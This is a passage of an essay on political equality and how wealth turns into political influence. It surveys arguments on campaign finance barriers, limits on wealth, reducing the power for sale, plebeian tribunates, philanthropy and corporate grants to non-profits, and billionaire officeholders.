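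Lessig's reasoning suggests that nothing would be wrong if the Lesters were a perfect cross-section of the country, because they would want what everyone else wants. For this reason, Richard Hasen, another legal scholar, has argued that dependence corruption is really a complaint about inequality. Lawyers have a motive to describe it as something else, since the Supreme Court does not accept equality as a reason for limiting election spending. In an abstract on the Election Law Blog, Dan Tokaji complains that the ban on egalitarian reasons stops Americans from talking honestly about the most important value that regulation might serve.

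Still, objections to dependence on donors and objections to unequal chances of winning office lead to different judgments of rich candidates who pay for their own campaigns. The billionaire Ross Perot ran for president in 1992 and 1996 largely at his own expense and owed donors nothing. By Lessig's standard he was cleaner than an ordinary senator, but he had a chance of winning office that no equally gifted bus driver could have had. Pevnick observed in *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform* that Donald Trump owed some of his surprising popularity in 2016 to not relying on large donors. Voters who liked him for that were worried about dependence on donors rather than unequal chances.

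### Groups with no prospect of power

Khaitan's *Political insurance for the (relative) poor* (2019) is about the poorest fifth of a population by income and wealth, including those whose basic needs the state has met. Khaitan distinguishes a constitution's stability from its legitimacy by the standards of political morality. A constitution is stable if every group strong enough to wreck it has enough of a stake to leave it alone, and much of the writing on inequality is about whether the middle class has such a stake. Khaitan argues that a regime loses its legitimacy if it excludes the very poor, even though they may be too weak to threaten anybody.

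Khaitan starts from Rawls's requirement that everyone have a fair opportunity to influence political decisions. People disagree about what this involves, but he thinks they should at least agree that a group lacks this opportunity if it permanently or semi-permanently has no real prospect of even a small share of power. He calls this political lockout. He argues that power is convertible, subtle and resilient, so extreme inequality will lock out the poor even though they can vote. He concludes that a liberal constitution has to prevent extreme inequality or stop it from turning into political inequality. He is not troubled by moderate inequality, because he thinks the danger begins only above some threshold, which he does not try to locate.

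The argument depends mostly on the prediction that extreme inequality will lock poorer people out of politics. Bartels's finding that senators gave no weight to the poorest third would support this prediction. The survival of the welfare state counts against complete lockout, since poorer voters have helped elect governments that spent heavily on them.

Khaitan's position is close to political sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough of a say rather than an equal one. *Having enough of a say* defends this view partly by arguing that it can explain why it was wrong to deny the vote to women, Black people and the propertyless. They had too little say, which people can object to without believing in equality. A supporter of political sufficiency could accept a billionaire's newspaper as long as the poor still had enough influence. But influence is competitive, as Queralt and González-Ricoy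 stress, so what is enough today may not be enough once the billionaire buys a second newspaper. Ensuring that the poor have enough influence may therefore require some limit on the influence of the rich.

### Fame, free time and a popular cause

Money is only one source of unequal influence. McGinnis (2016) warns that if legislators may restrict speech because some speakers have disproportionate influence, they may regulate the press and even academics. According to *Public Choice and Political Equality*, political inequality would remain a significant problem even if wealth were distributed perfectly equally. Those who favour barriers against money in particular therefore need to explain why they single it out.

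A singer might rent a small flat, have no savings, and urge her ten million followers to vote against a dam. Rawls's definition mentions class, which has nothing to do with her influence. Queralt and González-Ricoy accept that charismatic and eloquent people will have more power even in a just society, because preventing this would require limiting what they may say. But singing ability is not political eloquence, and a citizen who argues better but has no followers might feel that she counts for less without good reason. Lessig would have little objection, since a candidate who courts the singer is courting the voters who follow her. A republican could object if the singer used her following to threaten legislators, but her followers can stop listening at any moment, while a tenant or employee often cannot safely ignore a landlord or employer.

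A retired teacher with unlimited free time attends every planning meeting and writes to his representative each week, while a cleaner with two jobs can do neither. Leisure depends partly on wealth, and a Rawlsian should care about differences in leisure that come from wealth. If everyone had as much free time as the teacher and most people spent it fishing, they would have no complaint on the dominant view, which takes political equality to mean equal opportunity for influence. *Political Equality of What?* (Wodak 2023) argues instead that the ideal is equality of influence itself. If that is right, the teacher's extra influence departs from political equality even when everyone could have matched it. The departure is small, however, because he can attend only one meeting at a time.

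The last case is an heiress who pays for a campaign to clean up the rivers, which 70 per cent of the public already want, and Parliament passes the law. Khaitan would not object, because the campaign has locked nobody out. Rawlsians and republicans would object that the heiress chose which popular cause would succeed, while cheaper bus fares, which may be just as popular, found no sponsor, and that she could change her mind next year. These are real objections, but they seem slight beside the good done in a case like this. The case against rich donors is much stronger if donors as a group want different things from everyone else, which is an empirical question.

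There are good practical reasons to start with money when limiting political influence. Unlike a teacher's hours, money can be accumulated without limit and given to someone else. It also buys other sources of influence, including publicity and other people's time. And a limit on donations applies to every message alike, whereas a limit on fame would require officials to decide who is too popular. These reasons do not show that the influence of money is a unique wrong.

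Pevnick, a political theorist at New York University, thinks that egalitarian reformers have often used principles too crude to separate acceptable from unacceptable sources of influence. He criticises Hasen's ideal of "equality of inputs", which holds that voters should have roughly equal political power. If Hasen's book persuaded legislators, Hasen would have far more influence than an ordinary citizen, and nothing would be wrong with that. If persuasion did not count as power, however, a billionaire could spend without limit on advertisements that made serious arguments. Pevnick thinks equality of opportunity is a better principle for drawing the distinction, though he has doubts about it too.

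Pevnick also separates formal power, such as a vote, from informal power, the ability to get others to use their formal power as one wishes. The casino owner Sheldon Adelson could spend a fortune on Newt Gingrich's presidential campaign, but he could not make voters choose Gingrich. Hasen proposed giving every voter a $100 voucher for political donations and capping individual spending at $25,000 on any one election and $500,000 over two years. Pevnick notes that this would still let the richest spend five thousand times as much as many other citizens. He then imagines the media owner Rupert Murdoch offering all candidates free airtime in exchange for five thousand votes of his own. Most people would find Murdoch's proposal much worse than Hasen's, though both trade some equality for more debate. This is a fair point against Hasen's formula, but it does not show that informal inequality is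 harmless, because an egalitarian can treat an unequal vote as an especially serious wrong and still object to unequal influence.

### Does equality cost too much debate?

Estlund, in *Political Quality* (2000), defends some unequal influence on the ground that democratic decisions tend to be better when people discuss them more. He doesn't claim that the rich are wiser or have a right to spend as they like. A debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty is less equal than one in which each side speaks for two, but a listener would probably learn more from the longer debate.

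Estlund assumes that, for any given amount of discussion, a more equal distribution leads to better decisions. He also assumes that moving away from equality does more harm than good unless everyone ends up with more input, meaning the absolute amount a person puts into politics, measured in money. From these assumptions he derives a rule, modelled on Rawls's difference principle, that no departure from strict equality improves decisions unless everyone's input rises. Even then the inequality may be too great, and he does not claim to know how much extra discussion makes up for a given amount of inequality.

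He illustrates this with a city of 200,000 voters, each of whom puts $5 into campaigns, the most the city can manage while keeping contributions equal. The city then starts selling vouchers that campaigns can redeem for $50. Each voter's first voucher costs $50, the second $87.50, and the fifth $468.95, and the profit pays for a free voucher for everyone who buys none. If 1% of voters buy one voucher, another 1% buy two, and so on up to five, the free voucher is worth about $14. The smallest input is then about $19, the largest is $255, and total spending rises from $1 million to more than $5 million.

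Each non-buyer now puts in almost four times as much as before, but her share of the total, which Estlund calls influence, has fallen by about a quarter. Whether she is better off depends on whether campaigning always has room for people to say more, or one person's gain is another's loss. Estlund can reply that the aim is better decisions, not preserving her share, and this is a strong reply if voters take in the extra discussion.

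Bennett (2020), in *An Epistemic Argument for an Egalitarian Public Sphere*, argues that more campaign spending often does not leave voters better informed. When spending on a campaign doubles, voters do not spend twice as long thinking about it. The candidates bid against each other for the same attention, the price of advertising rises, and voters stop hearing from those with less money. Rich donors are also few and tend to share a political outlook. In 2017, 1,163 registered donors supplied half of all private funding for British political parties. So more speech can leave voters knowing less of what they need. Bennett argues that a voter who has heard about the strengths and weaknesses of both candidates is more likely to choose well than one who has heard a greater number of true things, all in favour of one candidate.

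Bennett directs this argument mainly at Pevnick's *Does the Egalitarian Rationale for Campaign Finance Reform Succeed?* (2016), which makes a narrower case than Estlund's. Pevnick claimed only a presumption against limiting campaign spending, because spending usually exposes voters to more ideas. Perot raised issues that other candidates ignored, and people who rejected his views had at least heard them. Bennett's argument is convincing when applied to the hundredth advertisement for a well-known view, but much less so when applied to Perot, because rules that restrict such repetition could also keep out an unknown candidate with something new to say. Public money for new candidates would help, as long as the rules for getting it did not favour established parties.

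In practice, Estlund and Bennett disagree less than it may seem. Estlund says his principle probably could not justify the very unequal American campaign spending of his day. He disagrees with egalitarians mainly about what to do once a society has equal but modest funding and some citizens would pay to add more.

### Barriers that fit each complaint

A cap on donations fits both Rawls's and Lessig's views, but Rawls's view requires more. To secure the fair value of political liberties, the law would also have to limit what candidates like Perot spend on their own campaigns and what rich people spend on their own political advertisements, and the state would have to help fund parties. Hasen's caps and vouchers come close to this. Rawls's principle does not require rival candidates to have equal funds, because it is about citizens' chances to influence politics. Pevnick (2019), in *Should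 campaign finance reform aim to level the playing field?*, argues that equal funding for rivals lacks a convincing justification anyway.

Lessig is more interested in where campaigns get their money than in how much they spend. In *Republic, Lost* he proposed returning the first $50 of each voter's taxes as a voucher, which voters could give to candidates who accepted only vouchers and donations of up to $100. The people funding these candidates would then be much closer to the whole electorate. His proposal would leave a billionaire free to campaign for himself, and would do nothing about the factory owner.

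Republican theorists want to remove unchecked power, so they have reason to support limits on how much of the press or of a vital service one owner may control, even when the owner has behaved well. Disclosure serves this aim only where someone can act on what it reveals. Some republicans also want institutions that exclude the rich. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), the political theorist John McCormick proposed an American tribunate of fifty-one citizens, chosen by lot from outside the wealthiest tenth of households, with the power to veto a limited number of federal decisions. A tribunate could veto a federal law that favoured the factory owner, but it could not stop him from closing the factory.

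Estlund's approach suggests charging donors more for each further donation, instead of capping donations, and using the proceeds to fund everyone else's. Khaitan would judge any of these measures by how they affect the poorest fifth, and could accept large donations if that group had a guaranteed share of power. He expects a good constitution to combine such barriers with rules that prevent extreme economic inequality.

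## Block the conversion, cap the wealth, or limit the power for sale

A society that objects to the political influence of the rich can respond in several ways. It can leave fortunes alone but put barriers between them and politics. It can limit the fortunes themselves. It can reduce what officials are able to grant or withhold, so that there is less power to buy. Or it can assume that wealth will always influence elected politicians, and give ordinary citizens a separate body with the power to check them. Defenders of each strategy tend to think the others will fail, and many of their criticisms are right.

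### Barriers alone

Philosophers call relying on barriers alone the insulation strategy. If it worked, nobody would have to decide how much inequality is too much. The philosopher Jeppe von Platz argues that only evidence can settle whether it works, and that anyone who calls insulation impossible has to show that no feasible scheme would succeed.

In *The Price of Democracy* (2020), the French economist Julia Cagé found that several countries, including France, Germany and Italy, give tax relief on political donations, so poorer taxpayers help pay for the political preferences of the rich. She would ban corporate donations, strictly limit election spending, and cap individual donations at €200 a year. Each voter would receive a voucher, worth €7 in France, to spend on a political movement. Newspapers could become non-profit organisations whose investors could never withdraw their capital,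 and any part of an investor's stake above a tenth of the capital would carry only a third as many votes per euro. Cagé would also reserve between a third and half of the seats in parliament for members elected from lists that reflect the occupations of the population.

Issacharoff and Karlan (1999) had already given the standard reason to doubt schemes like this in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, where they argued that "political money, like water, has to go somewhere". People spend money on politics because they care about the outcome and think that spending helps. Limiting one kind of spending changes neither, so they look for another.

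Suppose a property company may no longer give a large sum to a candidate, so it gives the money to her party instead. If the law then caps donations to parties, the company can pay an independent committee or run housing advertisements that contain no appeal to vote. If the law forbids such advertisements near an election, the company can start a newspaper. Issacharoff and Karlan ask what reformers would do if the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, began to print its own election coverage. Each new limit restricts more speech than the last, until legislators are regulating the press.

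They also argue that the new outlets can be worse than the old ones. A party has to appeal to many kinds of voter across many issues, which limits what any one donor can get from it. A group that campaigns on a single issue doesn't have that reason to compromise, and nobody can vote it out. In 1998 Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin, a leading advocate of reform, voluntarily limited his campaign's funds. When his opponent's advertising pushed him down in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran a burst of advertisements that helped save his seat. Independent spending in Wisconsin had also risen sharply after the state limited contributions in 1994.

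The comparison with water overstates the case, since donors who have to change channels often lose some influence. Issacharoff and Karlan note that many organisations dislike spending independently. The candidate they want to help may resent losing control of her campaign, and her opponent will remember who attacked him. Many donors therefore give to both sides. Television advertisements are a poor substitute for a donation that earns a friendly hearing from whoever wins, so a cap can reduce influence even if donors spend every dollar elsewhere. The objection that money leaks around limits also applies to other strategies, because someone who faces a limit on wealth can move money into trusts, give it to relatives or leave the country.

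### What good barriers would still let through

Critics can object to insulation even if no one evades its rules. Caranti and Alì (2021), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, consider it largely insufficient against donors who buy votes or decide who can afford to run. They think it useless against spending that shapes opinion and against the influence investors have because others depend on them. In *Enlarging Political Imagination*, Nunzio Alì applies this judgment to Cagé's proposals. He is more favorable to her rules on donations, which he thinks might deal with vote-buying and gatekeeping, though a €200 ceiling may be too strict to reconcile with freedom of expression. He mainly argues that her scheme would leave poorer citizens open to domination even if everyone obeyed it.

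Rich people shape opinion through research grants, cultural projects and charities as well as through parties. In *Political Inequality*, Cagé counts the growing concentration of both charitable and political donations as part of the problem. But if parliament applied her rules for newspapers to charitable foundations and small donors gained real control, Alì expects that rich founders would choose another legal form, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did when they set up their philanthropic initiative as a limited liability company. If small donors did not gain control, perhaps because they shared the founder's outlook, the rich would keep both their influence and their tax relief. Owners and advertisers can also exert influence in ways that no voting rule covers. Cagé reports that the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault withdrew advertising from *Le Monde* because he disliked its reporting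 on the Paradise Papers, a leak of files about offshore finance.

Alì also doubts that reserved seats would help much, because the new members would debate within a range of opinion that wealthy people had helped to set. None of Cagé's rules would stop a company from cutting its investment in a country that passed a costly environmental law. Alì concludes that only limits on economic inequality can prevent domination, though he would still adopt Cagé's vouchers, the ban on corporate donations and a cap on very large gifts.

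Alì makes a good case that the rich would keep some extra influence under any barriers proposed so far. He does not show how much, so von Platz could reply that a modest advantage is not domination. Alì's own remedy also leaves unsolved part of the problem he finds in Cagé's. If a town depends on a factory, its council will still fear the factory's closure when ten thousand small shareholders own it instead of one man.

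### A weak barrier and a growing fortune

A small calculation shows another difficulty with insulation. "Efficient Rent Seeking" (1980), by the economist Gordon Tullock, describes competition for political favours as a kind of lottery in which spending buys tickets. Adapted to wealth, his formula gives a person's share of influence as w^e divided by the sum of everyone's w^e, where w is wealth and e measures how strongly wealth converts into influence. A barrier lowers e. At e = 1, someone with twice the wealth has twice the influence. At e = 0, everyone has the same influence, because any positive number raised to the power of zero is one.

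Suppose ninety-nine people each have a wealth of 1 and one person has a wealth of 99. Without a barrier (e = 1), the rich person has 50% of the influence. A barrier that halves e reduces her share to about 9%, still about ten times anyone else's, and a perfect barrier (e = 0) reduces it to 1%. But if her fortune grows to 9,801 while everyone else's stays the same, her share at e = 0.5 returns to 50%, because the square root of 9,801 is 99.

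| Rich person's wealth | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 23% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 99 | 50% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 9,801 | 99% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

The fortune would reach 9,801 in about 68 years if it grew by 7% a year, or in about 25 years at 20%. Legislators would have to halve e again by then to keep her share at 9%.

The model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured e for a real society, and the formula assumes that everyone devotes the same fraction of their wealth to politics. It also leaves out rich people who oppose each other. Within those assumptions, growing fortunes will overcome a barrier that only weakens conversion. Under a hard ceiling, where the law let nobody put more than 2 units into politics and everyone obeyed, the rich person would have about 2% of the influence however rich she became. Leaks are therefore more serious than they may look,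 because enough of them would turn the ceiling into a barrier that only weakens conversion.

### An upper limit on wealth

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns would limit the fortunes themselves. She coined the term limitarianism for the view that, at least in the world as it is, nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. In *Why Limitarianism?*, Robeyns (2023) restates two arguments for it. One is that the money could meet urgent needs, such as relieving poverty or responding to climate change. The other, her democratic argument, is that very large fortunes threaten political equality, and that society should limit wealth because no institution can keep money from influencing politics.

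Robeyns originally drew the limit at what she calls the riches line, the point above which more money no longer helps a person to flourish. She means flourishing as a political community would define it for public purposes, so the line does not rise for someone who values owning several yachts. She thinks the surplus above the line is particularly dangerous to democracy. A nurse who gives €1,000 to a campaign may have to give up a holiday, but a billionaire can give €10 million without flourishing any less, so he has little reason to hold back.

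Defenders of insulation deny her premise that wealth cannot be walled off from politics. Many theorists have assumed without argument that it can be. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, in *Wealth and Power*, complain that theories of democracy and property often treat politics as if it were isolated from economic forces. Christian Schemmel argues that limits on wealth are also preferable because barriers require the state to watch how people spend their money. He compares a limit on wealth to disarmament, which is safer than leaving people their weapons and forbidding them to fire. But to enforce a limit, the state would still have to find and value people's assets.

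*Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism* (Timmer, 2018) replies to two objections to that argument from Alexandru Volacu and Adelin-Costin Dumitru. They read Robeyns as proposing a 100% tax on income above the riches line. Few people would go on earning money they could not keep, so the tax would raise less than a lower one and leave less to spend on urgent needs. It would also take away money that generous rich people give to good causes.

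Timmer answers that limitarians have other policies available. In the 1920s, the Italian thinker Eugenio Rignano proposed one of them, an inheritance tax that falls more heavily on older wealth. Suppose a woman inherits €1 million and earns another €3 million. When she dies, the state taxes the €3 million lightly and the €1 million heavily, and when her son dies, it taxes what remains of her €3 million heavily too. She still has a reason to work, because she can pass on what she earned. Timmer also doubts that the rich give their money away fairly, and points out that people of more moderate means can pool their donations.

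Rignano's tax addresses the worry about incentives, but it falls lightly on people who made their own money, including the founders of the largest technology companies. A founder could keep a vast fortune, and the influence that comes with it, until he died. If limitarians want to limit such fortunes during the founders' lifetimes, they face the incentive objection again.

Volacu and Dumitru also doubt that a limit would produce political equality. They imagine a society in which everyone has €100,000. Some people spend theirs on expensive holidays, while others pool theirs to influence politics and end up with much more say. Timmer replies that limits on wealth are only a partial remedy. They make the cost of political spending more equal, and they reduce the useful contacts and habits that come with family wealth. They also bring people's interests closer together, so that whoever spends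 on politics is more likely to want what others want.

Volacu and Dumitru's example is weaker than it looks, because everyone in it had the same means and those with less influence chose the holiday. Rawls's fair value of the political liberties concerns equally motivated citizens, so the holidaymakers have no complaint under it. Caranti and Alì make a better version of the objection. A household just under the riches line, which might be €200,000 a year, can still spend far more on politics than one on €20,000, and could sacrifice some comfort to do so. Lowering the line would reduce this gap, but it would also reduce economic freedom and efficiency further.

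They would therefore limit the distance between rich and poor, which they call proportional justice. From research on the United States, they derive a maximum income of 29 times the average income of the poorest fifth, after taxes and benefits. If that average were $20,000, the maximum would be $580,000, and if it rose to $25,000, the maximum would rise to $725,000. This would give the rich a reason to want the poor to do better. The Tullock formula supports a relative limit over a fixed one, because influence in it depends only on relative wealth, so doubling everyone's wealth changes nobody's share. Robeyns now accepts that the democratic argument may call for a relative limit, though she still thinks that surplus money deserves special attention.

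### Where a republican would draw the line

Republicans, who want nobody to live under another's unchecked power, disagree about what a limit on wealth is for. In a 2020 article, Dumitru argued that they should adopt Robeyns's riches line, above which people have more money than they need to flourish. He reasoned that people need enough money to be independent, and that the state can collect it from those above the line without violating anyone's rights, because it would take only surplus money. He thought that non-domination alone could justify a minimum for everyone but no maximum.

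Icardi (2023), in *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism*, replies that the amount a person needs to flourish has no fixed relation to the amount that lets her dominate politics. If the first amount, the riches line, is higher, people below it can still control public decisions. Icardi would set the limit where wealth gives its owner influence that formal rules cannot contain, which she expects to be well above what citizens own on average. In her example, a government can ignore a rich man's threat to move his capital abroad if taxes rise, provided he owns only slightly more than his neighbours. A maximum can therefore be justified by non-domination alone without becoming the same as the minimum. She also rejects any trade-off between non-domination and flourishing, because people under another's power can pursue their aims only with permission.

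Icardi has the better argument on republican premises, though her example works best for one man acting alone. If ten thousand moderately rich people each decide to move their savings, the government faces the same problem, and limiting individual wealth will not solve it. A republican could accept this, since a crowd with no common plan does not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, but other critics of unequal influence would be less satisfied.

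If the rich already sway the legislature that sets the limit on wealth, it will choose one that suits them. Icardi concludes that the limit has to be in place before democratic politics begins, as a condition of it, like the equal right to vote. She recognises that this would come far too late for countries that already have very rich citizens.

### Less power to buy

Freiman argues that economic limits strengthen the motive for capture. He compares taxpayers to customers in a bar where the bartender gives free drinks in return for good tips. No sensible customer would tip $7 for a free $5 drink, but many would if the drink cost $10, so an owner who wants to stop the practice should not raise her prices. By the same reasoning, if a government can take twice as much from a rich man, influencing the tax code is worth twice as much to him. Heavy taxes also make business less rewarding compared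 with politics, so he may put less effort into business and more into politics.

A strict limit on wealth is the extreme case, because a man with $900 million above the line would come out far ahead if he spent $100 million on lobbyists and got the law repealed. Freiman considers the reply that full equality would leave nobody with enough money to buy political influence. He answers that its supporters either assume that everyone complies, in which case the rich would not be abusing their wealth anyway, or must admit that the rich may defeat the measure. But a law can succeed without universal goodwill, since tax offices collect a great deal of money from people who would prefer not to pay. Whether a law succeeds is an empirical question, as Freiman himself says. Denmark, which has some of the highest taxes in the world, regularly ranks at or near the top for clean government, though such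 rankings measure bribery better than lobbying.

His reasoning suggests leaving officials with less to sell, a strategy he does not propose in that paper. The economist James Buchanan and others in public choice, which applies economic reasoning to politics, have argued for something like it. A constitution might require taxes and subsidies to follow general rules, so that no legislator could exempt a single company. In Tullock's original contest, where each competitor chooses how much to spend, a smaller prize leads to less spending. Two equally matched firms competing at e = 1 for a $100 million subsidy would each spend $25 million, but for a $40 million subsidy they would each spend $10 million. However, the smaller prize does not make the contest fairer, and a citizen who could not afford to enter it before still cannot.

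Limiting the power for sale works well against subsidies and exemptions, because many people pay for them and few benefit. It works badly where citizens need the government to act. A state too weak to favour a factory owner may also be too weak to make him clean up his smoke, and he would gladly pay to keep it weak. Reducing public power also leaves in place private power like Pullman's, since he governed his tenants without the help of any official.

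### Institutions that the rich may not join

Other thinkers would counter the influence of the rich with public offices that the rich cannot hold. They draw on Rome, where only plebeians could serve as tribunes of the plebs, and on Machiavelli, who admired the arrangement. McCormick's proposed American tribunate would exclude the wealthiest tenth of households and experienced officeholders. Its members would serve for one year, during which they could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and call one national referendum.

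In *Systemic Corruption* (2020), the Chilean political theorist Camila Vergara argues that representative government drifts towards rule by the few even when its officials obey the law, so removing dishonest people will not stop the drift. She recommends adding a plebeian branch to the state, with a network of local assemblies in which ordinary citizens could propose reforms and strike down laws independently of the political parties.

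One advantage of choosing tribunes by lot is that they have no campaigns for anyone to finance. Lobbyists can still approach tribunes in office, but cannot promise to help them keep their seats, because tribunes cannot serve again. Icardi objects that McCormick leaves large fortunes in place and redesigns procedures that the rich can get around. Alì's point about reserved seats applies here too, since tribunes get their news from the same newspapers as everyone else. A tribunate also treats citizens unequally. A doctor whose household is just inside the wealthiest tenth could not serve, though she may have no more influence than a teacher outside it. McCormick's defenders can reply that she keeps her vote and can still run for Congress, where people like her are already well represented.

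### Using the strategies together

Barriers and limits on wealth support each other. In the Tullock example, a barrier that halves e gives the person with a fortune of 99 about 9% of the influence, and a limit of 29 without a barrier gives her 23%. With both, she has 5%, and her share does not rise over time because the limit keeps her fortune from growing. Legislators who do not depend on rich donors are also more likely to pass a wealth limit, and nobody under such a limit can easily afford to have the barriers repealed. This partly answers Icardi's question of who would set the limit. A country could start with barriers and a tax on inherited wealth, and tighten both as the influence of the rich declined.

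Limiting the power for sale conflicts with capping wealth, because a cap needs a tax office strong enough to take money from powerful people. The two approaches conflict more over how much the state may do than over how much discretion its officials have. A heavy tax with no exemptions gives lobbyists less to ask for than a light tax full of loopholes, so someone who wants to cap wealth can still accept Buchanan's demand for general rules. A tribunate could help enforce those rules by vetoing exemptions Congress might add.

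None of these strategies does much to reduce officials' dependence on a company that everyone needs. A government can sometimes transfer the company to a public body or its workers, or look for other suppliers, but it has to choose those remedies separately.

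## From wealth to status and expert authority

A dentists' association may persuade many health officials not to restrict sugar, but a soft-drinks company will persuade few, because officials know what it stands to lose. Rich people and companies therefore have reason to seek respect, or to support the experts, universities and charities that people already trust. Walzer thought honour should go to those who deserve it, which rules out buying it, but people who gain respect through money rarely seem to be buying anything.

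### How money becomes respect

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1986) distinguished three kinds of capital in *The Forms of Capital*. Economic capital is money and property. Cultural capital includes the knowledge and taste that people absorb at home and at school, objects such as paintings, and academic qualifications. Social capital consists of connections to people who feel some obligation to help.

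Turning money into cultural or social capital takes time and effort. A rich person can buy a painting in an afternoon, but learning to talk about it well takes years. Bourdieu compares this learning to getting a suntan, which no one can do for someone else. Money still helps, because rich parents can keep a child in education for longer.

Connections need a similar investment. If a property developer offers a museum director £5,000 on the day he wants her support in a planning dispute, she will recognise a bribe. If he has come to her openings for ten years, asked after her children and paid for the museum's new roof, she may gladly speak up for him, and it may never occur to either of them that he has bought her support. Bourdieu thinks the delay between gift and favour turns a debt into gratitude, and that people often hide the economic side of such exchanges from themselves.

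Disguising the payment is risky, since the director may not return the favour and the developer can hardly demand his money back. Bourdieu argues that people generally risk losing more when they hide the economic side of a transfer, and that they do so more often when the law obstructs open transfers, for instance through rules on inheritance. The second claim resembles Issacharoff and Karlan's view that political money always finds another outlet, but the first is more encouraging for anyone designing a barrier. If disguised routes waste more money, a law that only pushes donors towards them will still reduce the influence they get for each pound.

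Expertise is especially difficult to buy because an expert who visibly depends on whoever pays her loses much of the authority that made her worth paying. Bourdieu therefore asks how anyone can buy the knowledge without seeming to buy the person. Giving a research grant to a professor who keeps her university post does this better than paying her a salary.

Bourdieu also claims that economic capital is ultimately at the root of all other kinds of capital. It is hard to see what evidence could refute this, and some scholars earn great reputations with very little money. His account of how economic capital is disguised as other kinds does not depend on this claim.

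### Large gifts as power

In the years before 1913, John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, asked Congress to charter a foundation with very broad aims. His advisers offered to cap its assets, limit its lifetime and give public officials a say over its trustees, but the bill failed. New York State then granted a charter without these conditions. The political theorist Rob Reich (2018), in *Book Forum on Reich's Just Giving*, cites the episode as a reminder that Americans have not always welcomed such foundations.

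Reich argues that a large gift is an exercise of power, because the donor directs money towards public ends without answering to voters. Other taxpayers often help pay for the gift. Under a simple tax deduction, a £100 gift costs a donor taxed at 40% £60, a donor taxed at 20% £80, and a donor too poor to pay income tax the full £100.

In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that elite influence can be undemocratic even when donors are public-spirited and bypass formal political institutions. For example, a donor might offer a poor school district $50 million if it adopts a mathematics curriculum he admires, and the school board might accept because it cannot find the money elsewhere. The curriculum may be excellent, but parents who dislike it can vote out the board, not the donor. Rules that shield parliament from wealthy interests would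 not prevent this kind of influence.

Defenders of philanthropy often praise voluntary association as a foundation of democracy. Saunders-Hastings replies that this argument does not easily justify the usual form of tax relief, because the state subsidises gifts of money and offers nothing comparable for gifts of time.

Reich also defends foundations. Governments tend to fund what majorities want, and companies fund what sells, so a society with many independent donors will support a wider variety of projects. Foundations can also pay for experiments that take decades or will probably fail, and the state can adopt those that work. In the 1950s the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill, which the US government would not fund.

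McCormick's gift is easy to defend because the pill had to satisfy regulators and women could decline to take it, whereas the school district could not refuse so easily. The argument that philanthropy promotes variety also weakens when one foundation supplies most of the money in a field, since researchers who need grants learn what it tends to fund. At its strongest, that argument supports giving by many people, but a tax deduction that favours the richest does little to encourage this.

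### Gifts to groups that advise regulators

The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to a US association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence unclear. This one case cannot show that the money caused the change.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied US federal rulemaking, in which agencies have to publish proposed rules and consider public comments before finalising them. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' foundations. The sample covered 892 companies and 11,002 non-profits that had received such grants, all of which had commented at least once.

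A company's gift to a non-profit made the two 76% more likely to comment on the same rule the following year. The economists compared each pair with itself over time, so a lasting similarity in outlook cannot explain the result. After a recent gift, their comments were also more alike, and a check on tone showed that the two were not using similar words to disagree.

The agencies appeared to respond to these comments. When a company and a recent recipient of its donations had both commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation more similar to the company's comment. Among agencies that usually name commenters, the company's name also appeared 33% more often. Accounting for companies' spending on paid lobbyists did not change these results.

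Companies that give grants to groups may be buying the groups' comments to regulators, or they may be helping groups that already agree with them to speak up. Some cases look like purchases. For example, the Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and sent regulators comments copied from the company's lobbying material. The regulators later cut the state's energy-efficiency goals by 90%. But even if companies only help their allies, officials who don't know about the grants will mistake the company's and the group's comments for two independent opinions.

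The economists could not rule out that a new issue sometimes prompts both the gift and the comment. An agency can also discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it, so similar wording is better evidence that the agency considered the argument than that it wrote a favourable rule.

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what companies give through political action committees. The estimate is based partly on the fact that company foundations give more in districts whose representatives sit on committees that matter to the company. By the same estimate, about 94% of corporate giving has no detectable political motive, so a general suspicion of charity would be unfair.

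### Billionaires in office

Rich people can also offer their business success as a qualification for government. In *Billionaire Politicians*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts traced the careers of 2,072 people on the *Forbes* list of billionaires and found that 242 of them, or 11.7%, had sought or held formal political office. That count excludes the 37 who had political careers before they became rich. Billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered.

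China accounts for much of the worldwide figure, since 116 of its 319 billionaires had held or sought office. Without China the share falls to about 7%, and in the United States it was 3.7%. It was about 29% in autocracies and 5% in democracies. The three political scientists suggest that billionaires in democracies usually have easier ways to get what they want, such as donations, media ownership and friendships with politicians, while in autocracies they may need office to protect their fortunes. Most of these Chinese billionaires sat in bodies that approve decisions the Communist Party has already made, so they gained contacts and official approval but little power over the law.

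Billionaire candidates' 80% success rate does not show that voters admire wealth, because billionaires can choose when and where to run, outspend their rivals, and sometimes promote themselves through media they own. Those who win office tend to differ politically from other candidates. In the 187 cases where the researchers could compare parties, nearly three-quarters of the billionaires' parties were to the right of their country's median party.

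The data may understate the current American figure because, as the political science site Good Authority notes, the researchers started from the 2017 *Forbes* list. The Independent Media Institute's *How the US Is Driving the Rise of the Businessmen Politician* (2026) describes very rich people rapidly joining Donald Trump's second administration, in the belief that running companies had prepared them better than a political career would have. Running a large company well is some evidence that a person can run a department, but much weaker evidence of good judgement about vaccines or schools.

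### Paying for research on one's own products

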